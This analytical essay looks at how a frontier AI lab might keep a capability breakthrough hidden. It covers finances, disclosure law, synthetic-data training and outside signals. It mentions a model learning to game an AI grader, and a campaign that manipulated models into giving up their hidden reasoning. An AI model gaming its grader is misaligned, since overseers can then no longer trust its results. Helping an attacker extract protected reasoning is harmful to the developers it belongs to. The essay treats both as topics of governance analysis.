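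The cash isn't all spare, because Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. But a secret project would mostly need computing, so the lab could redirect capacity it was already paying for. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a contract in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters. At that price, six months of capacity costs $7.5 billion, a little below the bottom of the range.

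Income from weaker models would build up savings slowly. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.8 billion. At that rate, the company would need more than five quarters to save $10 billion and over thirteen years to save $100 billion. Revenue is more useful for covering a lab's ordinary bills while its cash goes to research.

A lab could also sell its best model at a high price to a few customers, such as trading firms, which might pay a great deal for a small advantage. Or it could use the model to trade on its own account. Anthropic has already limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, though for a different reason, and Fortune reported early estimates that they might pay about five times as much for it as for Opus. Having fewer customers limits how many organisations know about the model, but each customer still adds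 one.

Financial pressure therefore seems unlikely to stop a lab from keeping a breakthrough secret for a few months. It is much more likely to stop a lab from keeping one secret for years, because a company with $800 billion of commitments has to keep growing, and it can't do that for long if its products fall behind.

### Promises to disclose

If incentives can't be relied on, a lab could commit to openness in advance. In an AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo asks chief executives to promise publicly that they won't train AGI in secret, even if they doubt that secret training is possible. He would back the promise with reporting rules. Once a lab's models reached a set score on certain benchmarks, the lab would have to publish its best internal results on every capability it tracks and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally.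 It would also have to publish its argument that the models were safe, and employees could criticise that argument in public without asking permission.

In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported a looser promise from Anthropic: its new research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would publish more detail about how AI tools were speeding up the company's work. Jack Clark, the co-founder who heads the institute, put the chance at over 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Axios cautioned that the promise was also a way of positioning the company, which has built its brand on being the responsible lab.

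Anthropic published the first data in June, disclosing in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Favaro and Clark argue there that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the labs. Anthropic also asked labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Such a slowdown would be hard to arrange if the labs hid their progress from each other. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude was significantly helping to build its next version (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*).

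Anthropic has kept its promise so far, and these disclosures are good general warnings but poor specific ones. The promise as reported has no deadline and no penalty, and the company chooses which numbers to publish. The amount of code that engineers ship is also only a rough guide to progress, because much of the code may not matter. Keeping the promise has also served Anthropic's interests. The company was preparing to sell shares and planned to have AI build AI, so evidence that this was working was good advertising. Nobody has yet seen what it would do if accurate numbers threatened its business.

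A lab that sincerely promises to warn the public can't do so if it doesn't know what is happening. In November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic admitted in a new passage of the risks section that it had failed in the past to notice large increases in the speed of its research in time, and that it might again notice one only afterwards.

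### What does a listed company have to tell its shareholders?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). US securities law doesn't oblige a company with public shareholders to tell them about a breakthrough, even one worth billions.

Companies have no general duty to publish everything investors would want to know. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that silence isn't misleading unless the company had a duty to speak. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), it confirmed that the part of the main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements prohibits half-truths but not pure silence. A lab would therefore usually be safe if it said nothing about a new model, but not if it described its models in a way that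 left a false impression.

Companies still have several narrower duties. In their regular reports, they must discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. Between reports, they must disclose certain events, generally within four business days. The list includes major contracts, changes of chief executive and serious cyberattacks, but not the training of a model. Insiders may not trade on important information that the public doesn't have. A company that shares such information with selected investors must usually share it with everyone, unless those investors have agreed to keep it confidential.

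Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, has a rule that companies should promptly publish important news, such as new products and discoveries. But a company may wait if it can keep the matter confidential and disclosure would harm its legitimate business aims. A lab could fairly easily argue that it needs to wait to protect a research lead from competitors.

The law is therefore more likely to produce general warnings than specific ones. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was still playing down the danger. Readers learn from such language that the company takes the risk seriously enough to mention, but not what its newest model can do.

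The November amendment was more informative. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic said no existing model had crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress by AI, but that it might cross the threshold soon, judging by internal measurements and what it expected of its next models. If a future model did cross the threshold, Anthropic could stay quiet for a while, but it would risk misleading investors if it repeated the old assurance. The company will also find it harder to leave the subject out of its next report now that it has addressed it.

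Investors may still get the information late. Anthropic submitted the first draft of its S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, on 1 June. The draft's account of the risks was confidential at that point, according to MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026). A company must publish the filing and all its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October, almost five months after the regulator received the first draft.

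Shareholders who wanted to know more would have little power to force disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' profits against the interests of others affected by its conduct. Its leaders could use that duty to justify either warning the public early, at some cost to the share price, or keeping a dangerous model secret.

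## Could training on AI-generated data hide progress from outsiders?

A lab that doesn't release its best model can still use it to write training material, called synthetic data, for the next one. If each private model trained its successor this way, a lab could go through several generations and sell only a cheap model made from the latest. Customers would see the product improve but could never try the private models behind it.

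### How a model trains its successor

The lab starts with a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming tasks with tests or mathematics questions with known answers. The model tries each problem many times, writing out its reasoning. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ, and a few may succeed where most fail. A checker runs the code or compares the answers and keeps only the attempts that pass. Engineers call this rejection sampling. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) that many large labs use it and that it has helped train versions of Gemini, GPT, Llama and Claude.

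A model's successful attempt at a problem may include pages of dead ends. The lab can cut these out and train the next model on the cleaned transcripts, so that it learns to reach more directly the answers its predecessor found only after a long search. The new model then tries harder problems, and the lab trains the following model on its successes. At any point the lab can distil the current model into a smaller one that is cheap enough to sell.

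Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time. It will fail 300 independent attempts in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With 10,000 problems like this, the lab would run 3 million attempts and get about 30,000 correct transcripts, covering roughly 9,500 of the problems. If training on them raised the success rate to 10%, the new model would need only 29 attempts at a problem for the same 95% chance of solving it. For a harder problem that the old model solved once in 10,000 attempts, 300 attempts had a 3% chance of producing a solution. That chance would rise to 26% if the new model were also ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt at that problem.

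### Where it breaks down

If the model's success rate on a problem is zero, more attempts don't help. The lab can sometimes get around this by giving the model easier versions of the problem or a second chance. Patel and colleagues report that when Meta asked its Llama model to revise wrong answers, the second try was right 20% of the time. Even with these methods, the model has to succeed occasionally before the process can raise its success rate.

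The checker also has to be very reliable. Suppose it accepts 1% of wrong answers. If 1% of the model's 300 attempts are correct, the checker would pass about three correct transcripts and three incorrect ones, so half of the new training data would be wrong. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would pass about ten incorrect transcripts for each correct one. A checker that checks only the final answer will also keep transcripts that reach the right answer through lucky guesses or bad reasoning.

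Many tasks have no automatic checker. A computer can test whether a program runs, but not whether advice was wise or a research idea was worth a month of work. Labs partly fill this gap by using another model as the judge, and Patel and colleagues say that a better judge produces better data. But the judge's mistakes also get into the training data, and a model may learn to score well with the judge instead of doing the task well.

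Only part of AI research is easy to grade. Many experiments produce a score, such as how well a model predicts text, that a lab can use to check the AI's work. The choice of experiments is much harder to grade. A lab could therefore make fast, hidden progress on the engineering side of AI research while still depending on people to decide what to try.

Another objection is that models get worse when they learn from their own output, an effect called model collapse that was reported in a *Nature* paper. The forum essay *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* (2024) answers that this doesn't seem to happen when developers add the generated data to the original human data. A good checker should also help, because it supplies information the model didn't have. Model collapse is therefore a weak reason to expect the process to fail, at least on tasks a computer can check.

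### Gwern's argument

In January 2025, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that much of the value of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was in training its successor, o3, and that outsiders missed this because they were judging o1 as a product. Every problem that o1 solved could become a training example for o3. A model that searches for a while can match the performance of a far larger one, so its transcripts are a bit like training data from a more advanced future model. If labs use these models mainly to generate training data, Gwern wrote, outsiders "may never see the intermediate models".

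Gwern compared this to AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Each version's games trained the next version. Go players never got to try the version from a third of the way through training, and they didn't need to, because the final program was superhuman and cheap to run.

The method works because a player that searches ahead is much stronger than the same player without search, so its moves are worth imitating. Patel and colleagues report that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, scored about 5,200 with search and 3,000 without it on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The best humans scored about 3,800.

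Gwern also argued that the shortage of chips may give labs a reason to keep expensive models private. With the chips needed to answer a million customer questions, a lab could instead make 300 attempts at each of about 3,300 problems, if the answers are equally long. At a 1% success rate, that would give the lab about 10,000 correct transcripts. When a model costs a thousand times as much to run as an ordinary one, a lab may do better to keep it private and continue training and distilling until it has an equally good model with ordinary running costs. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1.

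Releasing a model takes more than chips. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists safety filters, user interfaces, legal work and arrangements with cloud companies. A public model also needs skills that don't help build its successor, like designing slides. Patel expects that labs in a hurry to automate AI research will increasingly see all this as a distraction.

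Gwern had serious doubts about how far the method would go. He didn't think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to, and he was partly trying to work out why its staff sounded so confident. He thought training on checkable problems might raise scores once and then stop working, and that skill at coding might not carry over to tasks like booking plane tickets. AlphaZero couldn't cheat at Go because the rules determine who won, but most tasks have no such clear test of success. Even in mathematics, a computer can confirm that a proof is valid but may not be able to judge whether the theorem is important. Still, he thought mastering mathematics and coding alone would matter enormously for AI progress.

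His doubt about valuable theorems looks weaker after Anthropic's 3-SAT result, but outsiders can't tell how much of the model's ability came from data written by earlier models.

### Did Anthropic hold back a large Claude 3.5?

The best-known supposed example of this kind of concealment is from 2024. Anthropic had sold Claude 3 in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and people expected the same of Claude 3.5. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that Anthropic's website listed Claude 3.5 Opus as coming "later this year" on 8 October but no longer mentioned it on 22 October, when an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. He guessed that Anthropic had cancelled or delayed the model. In a Bloomberg report that Willison quoted the following month, a spokesperson called the change a marketing decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company still planned to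 release Claude 3.5 Opus, but he wouldn't say when.

In December, Patel and colleagues gave another explanation. They wrote that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it performed well, but that Anthropic had used it to write synthetic data and grade answers for the new Sonnet instead of releasing it. They said Sonnet became much better while costing about the same to run, so selling the larger model no longer made economic sense. A month later, Gwern repeated this account as apparently true.

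Amodei denied it in late January 2025, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "not trained in any way that involved a larger or ...". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interpreted this as a rejection of the whole story about synthetic data from Opus.

Amodei probably meant to deny this rumour, since he used broad words and said he was contradicting rumours, but the dates leave some room for doubt. He wrote that Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, between about January and April 2024. That fits the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June. The rumour was about the October version, which Anthropic sold under the same name, and about extra training that would have come later. On a narrow reading, then, Amodei denied something SemiAnalysis hadn't claimed.

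Amodei didn't say whether 3.5 Opus existed. The same essay mentions that companies sometimes train larger models that aren't ready or that take more than one try to get right, which could explain why Opus vanished from the website even if it had no secret role. Amodei was in a position to know, though he also had an interest in how people saw his company. SemiAnalysis stated its version as fact without explaining how it knew. Amodei's denial deserves more weight, so the episode is poor evidence that a lab has hidden a model in this way. It does suggest that outsiders would struggle to tell if one had, since they noticed within two weeks that a model was missing but could only guess at what had happened to it.

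### What labs now disclose

The method is public. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek described it in detail in a report on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect about 600,000 reasoning transcripts, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, and trained R1 further on the result. It then used the same 800,000 examples to distil R1's abilities into six smaller models. That month Microsoft researchers published rStar-Math, in which a small mathematics model went through four rounds of training, mostly on its own checked solutions. A larger DeepSeek model supplied the data for the first round, so this wasn't pure self-improvement. The improved model then wrote the training data for three other small models.

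The leading American labs disclose far less. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the training data included "synthetic data generated by other models". The card has more than 200 pages, but its section on training data doesn't name those models or give the share of the data they generated. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the previous version's training data, training methods, size and architecture as undisclosed.

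Anthropic has been more open about how it uses its models internally. In April 2026, it reported that staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for data generation, among other things. In its August risk report, it said the same of Model 2. That is close to Gwern's prediction of a private model that writes training data. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also describes a Model 1, which was about as capable as Mythos 5 but which Anthropic didn't expect to deploy widely even among its own staff.

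"Data generation" could mean that Model 2 was solving problems for its successor to learn from, writing practice tasks, or grading conversations. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. An outsider who hears of an unreleased model therefore can't assume that it is being used to train the next product, or that it matters much.

Rumours spread quickly where public information is missing. Three days after the August report, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, suggested that Anthropic had already trained a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train Mythos 3. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) described accounts on X sharing the theory with siren emojis. Patel may have been right, but the risk report already contained better evidence of something similar.

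### Would rivals or former staff give it away?

Gwern's readers replied that other labs would soon copy o1, that companies hire each other's researchers, and that spies would get any remaining secrets. Gwern agreed that the secrets would get out. But he pointed out that using the method at a large scale takes enormous amounts of computing power, which a rival can't get by hiring someone who knows how it works. A researcher who changes jobs also doesn't bring the model or the millions of transcripts.

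R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, and Amodei judged that it essentially replicated o1. He said this type of training was new in January 2025 and labs had spent little on it, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Several companies could afford that, but he expected fewer to keep up once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions.

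DeepSeek also benefited from OpenAI's release of o1, which showed that the approach worked. A secretive lab could deny its rivals that advantage. Released models can also supply training data. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* (2026) reported that Chinese labs were a growing group of Astra customers and hoped to extract its capabilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes an operation, first seen in July, that manipulated conversations with models to get them to reproduce the private reasoning behind their answers, without breaking into any database.

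This weakens the reply that rivals will expose a hidden method by copying it, because a released model is much easier to copy than a private one. Labs also have good reason to hide the transcripts, which would show outsiders how a model thinks and help them copy it. In November, OpenAI explained in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) that protecting exact reasoning traces matters for cybersecurity too. And a rival that rediscovers the method gives the public no warning if it keeps its own best model private.

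### Which signs disappear, and which remain

The most obvious sign of progress that outsiders would lose is the release of each generation of models. If a lab trains a new model every six weeks but launches a product only twice a year, the public sees about one generation in four. Those products are distilled, so testing them gives only a lower bound on the abilities of the models they were distilled from.

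Labs may also buy less human data. Patel and colleagues report that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million on human judgments of answers for Llama 2. Spending like that involves outside firms and many workers, who can notice when a lab suddenly starts asking for, say, expert work in virology. A lab whose models write and grade their own problems needs fewer of these workers, but it still needs some. Anthropic's September system card reports that crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

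A surprisingly good small model can be a sign that a lab has a larger one. In January 2025, Google offered a fast reasoning model called Flash Thinking. Gwern judged from its speed that it was small, and inferred that Google probably had a larger, undisclosed model. Two months later, Google released the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model. That fits Gwern's guess, but it doesn't prove that the larger model existed in January or was used to train the smaller one.

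Small models improve even without a hidden teacher model. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of a given quality by a factor of about four each year, which would halve it every six months. Only an improvement well beyond the usual pace would be suspicious, and even then the lab might have found a better method on its own.

Uneven improvement across tasks is perhaps a better clue, because the process works best on tasks with reliable checkers. When Mythos Preview turned out to be exceptionally good at cyberattacks, Beren (2026) suspected in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had for the first time seriously trained a model on attack and defence, where a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. The guess is plausible, but Anthropic had already announced the model. Uneven improvement can help outsiders work out how a lab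 trained a model they know about, but it can't alert them to one they have never heard of.

The available measurements suggest that Anthropic's internal models were not many generations ahead of its public ones in 2026. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026) used METR's chart of Anthropic's models to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points on the capability index, or roughly two months of progress. But the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so a model that a small team used only to write training data would appear late or not at all.

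Training on AI-generated data also requires a lot of computing power, because the lab discards most of what its models generate, and the lab's employees know which models' output was used to train which others. Outsiders can't see either of these in the product.

New rules could make the hidden generations visible. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Dwarkesh Patel would also require the model to be open to the public for those 90 days, so a lab could still train models privately but would have to release them before building on them. To enforce the rule, an inspector would need to know which model wrote each successor's training data, which Anthropic's system card doesn't disclose.

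## What could outsiders infer from chips, electricity, money and rivals?

Anyone can look at a satellite photograph of a data centre, read a listed company's accounts or download a rival's model. This evidence would be available even if a lab silenced all its employees. Most of it suggests that AI as a whole is growing fast. It gives a specific warning only if it reveals what a particular lab is doing with its chips, which is much harder to see.

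### Data centres

The largest AI data centres take a year or more to build and draw as much electricity as a city. Their owners need permits, power contracts and grid connections, many of which leave public records. The research nonprofit Epoch AI keeps databases of AI data centres, chip sales and AI companies.

An analyst can use a site's cooling equipment to estimate how many chips it holds. Nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat, so the cooling capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's power use. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers and cooling. A one-gigawatt site could therefore run about 700,000 of them.

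That is an estimate of how much computing the owner could do, but it doesn't show what the computing is for, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions, run experiments or write synthetic data. The pattern of electricity use might help distinguish training from serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, whereas customers' demand follows the working day. But the public doesn't have the power company's meter readings. Thousands of AI agents doing secret research would also use electricity in much the same way as thousands working for customers.

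New construction is weak evidence too. A lab may build because it expects more customers or fears a shortage of chips, and it has to start long before it knows which models will run there. A leap from better software would need no new building. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, a gain that photographs of data centers would not show.

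### How much computing does a frontier model need?

Outsiders usually use training compute to infer capabilities from chips. Models trained with more operations have generally been better, so the lab with the biggest training run ought to have the best model. On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data summarised Epoch's estimates, which showed that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The top seven models all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

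Anthropic was missing from that list, although its models were among the strongest in the world. Two days later its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This helps explain the omission. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

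A forum discussion of the news contains a good example of how an estimate can go wrong. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that the disclosure undermined agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. In reply, Vladimir Nesov revised a guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 series had initially used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

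Active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one token. Nesov had assumed 650 billion of them and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10²⁶. The new guess of 450 billion and 60 tokens per parameter gives about 7 × 10²⁵. Nesov had worked partly from the profit Anthropic probably made on each answer and how efficiently it ran its chips. Outsiders can't check either, and fairly modest changes to the assumptions cut the result by a factor of four.

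Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, and its statement that "most" of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs may leave out its best ones. Nesov pointed out that the statement would still be true if Mythos and Fable had used more. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also supported a lower legal threshold that would probably cover more Claude models, so Anthropic is less likely to have understated the numbers to avoid regulation.

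机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a lab could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶, even if it put no limits on the speed of its own research. If he is right, the size of a lab's largest run is a poor guide to what its models can do. Distillation makes it an even poorer guide, because the compute-intensive training of the model that wrote the data counts as a separate run.

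A company with very few chips is still unlikely to be leading the field in secret. Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. But outsiders can't use computing power to tell which of the companies with plenty of chips has made a breakthrough.

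Kaplan also published scores for three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. That 6.9-point lead was larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The September model, at 181.8, also scored higher than Fable 5.2. An outsider could not have calculated these scores from the company's chips or electricity use.

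### Would a hidden project show up in the accounts?

Money is easier to track now that some labs publish accounts. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was roughly tripling each year.

A frontier training run could be a tiny part of such a bill. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing that quarter. Spending that grows fourfold a year rises by about 40% in three months. That ordinary increase would add $4 billion to the next quarter's bill, enough to pay for nearly thirty such runs.

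An outsider could instead estimate how much computing power a lab has, subtract what its customers use and ask what the rest is for. A large unexplained share might mean that the lab was running large numbers of AI researchers. But both estimates are rough. Suppose a lab has a million chips and customers use half of them, and outsiders know the first number to within 10% and the second to within 30%. The errors are then 100,000 and 150,000 chips. If they are independent, the remainder is uncertain by about 180,000 chips, since √(100² + 150²) ≈ 180. A month-long run of 10²⁶ operations needs fewer than 100,000 chips, so it could go unnoticed within that uncertainty.

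Better estimates wouldn't settle the question. Every frontier lab openly uses many of its chips for research, so a big remainder is normal. A sudden change in the remainder would be more informative, but a lab preparing an ordinary new model might also cause one.

Labs could themselves report how they divide their computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needed more information, and gave a snapshot of its own allocation. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) asked all frontier labs to make such reports regularly and let outside auditors check them.

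The most detailed version of this idea is Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). A lab would log each job's chip-hours and user, sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers and improving capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen's biggest worries include labs using computers outside the log and labelling capability research as something else. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat.

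If that means 6% of all the lab's computing, it would have been about $600 million for Anthropic in the third quarter, enough for four runs of 10²⁶ operations. Audited reports would therefore be good at revealing that a lab had moved most of its chips from customers to research, but much worse at revealing a single important model.

### Hiring, papers, markets and strange results

A lab whose models could do research would need fewer junior researchers, so its hiring might slow while its spending on chips kept rising. Journalists and recruiters can track hiring through job adverts and staff profiles. But companies also stop hiring to save money, and executives often say they want smaller teams of better people. A lab that wanted to avoid attention could also move staff to other projects instead of dismissing them.

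A gap in published research can be revealing, as it was when a Soviet physicist noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped. Such a gap is most informative in a field where people normally publish, but frontier labs already keep many of their methods secret, and McCandlish says they usually withhold training compute for competitive reasons. Our World in Data reports that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so another missing figure would hardly stand out.

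Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, wants labs to publish the data on algorithmic progress that outsiders would need to judge whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. This data would provide a useful general warning, but a lab could publish it without describing its latest model.

Share prices combine the guesses of many people with money at stake. If news of a breakthrough leaked, a lab's shares might rise while its rivals' fell, without a public announcement to explain it. But a rumoured contract or takeover could have the same effect. Investors, like other outsiders, also can't see what the lab is doing, and the insiders who know more mostly can't legally trade on it. The price might therefore move only after the news had already leaked some other way.

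Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are also limited to questions that somebody can settle in public. Polymarket has run markets on which company would have the best AI model at the end of a month and settled them with a public leaderboard. A trader who knew about a secret model would win nothing unless the model appeared on the leaderboard in time. Markets on when a lab will release its next model are more likely to attract informed bets, but a release date doesn't show how capable the model is.

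The last of these signs is a scientific result whose origin nobody can explain. An anonymous proof of a famous conjecture would be striking, because mathematicians could check it without trusting whoever posted it, but they couldn't tell from the proof whether it came from a hidden model or from a person working with a public one. A single result might also depend a lot on luck. A run of major results in unrelated fields, all from people connected to one lab, would be harder to explain without a hidden model. But a lab hiding a model has no need to publish such results, and the labs that found important results in 2026 mostly announced what they had done.

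### Why common signs are weak evidence

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a particular lab has made a hidden leap, meaning that it secretly has a model far stronger than any the public knows of. Then it starts building a huge new data centre. Labs that have made a leap might do this 60% of the time, and labs that haven't might do it 40% of the time. These inputs are illustrative, as are the others in this calculation. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a leap is now:

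(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.030 ÷ 0.410 ≈ 7%

The data centre has barely changed anything. Now take a sign that also appears 60% of the time with a leap but only 2% of the time without one:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.030 ÷ 0.049 ≈ 61%

If two signs are equally likely after a leap in AI capability, the one that rarely appears without a leap is far more informative. A lab turning away most paying customers while using as much electricity as before might be such a sign, although a chip shortage could also explain it.

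Several weak signs are much weaker evidence together if they have a common cause. Five signs like the data centre would raise the chance from 5% to about 29% if they were independent. But a lab whose business is booming will build data centres, spend more, sign power contracts and see its shares rise, all for the same reason.

Watching for many rare signs can also produce false alarms. If analysts watch for 50 independent signs, each with a 2% chance of appearing when nothing unusual has happened, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear anyway. Analysts should therefore decide in advance which signs would worry them, or they will keep finding cause for alarm. The absence of a sign is mildly reassuring. For example, not seeing the second sign would lower the chance of a leap from 5% to about 2%.

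### Rivals

Competitors sometimes prompt each other to disclose information. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published similar ones on 22 November, including a result for an unreleased OpenAI model. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". Within two weeks, the public had evidence that both labs had something stronger than their best products.

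The public can also learn of a capability that one lab is keeping secret when a rival reaches the same level and releases its own model, even if people never learn who had it first. Open-weight models provide especially clear evidence because anyone can download their weights and test them freely. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its index of many benchmarks, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

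Rivals seem to be catching up faster than they used to. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and others then work out how. Open models took about eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 took only 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the period of useful AI agents.

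Later entrants can also use less hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a developer four months behind would need about 25% to 40% of the compute the leader had used.

This is a reason to doubt that a lab could keep an ordinary lead secret for years, but it doesn't mean every secret will come out within four months. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own work.

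The four months also cover only the time between releases, and the leader had its model before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. If an open model took another four months to catch up, the capability would have existed for nearly eight months before anyone could download an equally capable model.

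Rivals also find a private model much harder to copy than a released one. The catch-up times come almost entirely from models that rivals could use, so catching up with a model that nobody outside the lab has seen would probably take longer.

During an intelligence explosion, a lag of a few months could mean a very large gap in capability. If every lab gains 2 points a month on Epoch's index, a rival four months behind trails by 8 points. If the leader then automates its research and starts gaining 10 points a month, it will be 40 points ahead by the time the rival reaches the level where the leader's acceleration began. At 2 points a month, the rival would need another 20 months to cover that distance. The public could use the rival's new model to estimate where the leader had been four months earlier.

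The leader might not pull away like this. Some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could get less from automated research than it expected. Davidson thinks this effect is real but small. The leader's rivals may also be close behind. The near-tie over the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were much closer to each other than open-weight developers were to either, and they may automate their research at about the same time. If that happened, neither would have a long lead over the other, but both could be far ahead of anything the public had seen, and each would have its own advances to keep secret.

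## Would employees tell the public?

A lab's chips and accounts reveal little about its newest model, but many of its employees have used it. Some gossip with friends at other companies, and some leak to reporters, usually anonymously. An employee who is worried about danger or lawbreaking can report it to an authority, in which case the law may forbid the lab from retaliating, or can speak out publicly. Only leaks and public statements go straight to the public, and US law protects them much less than it protects reports to officials.

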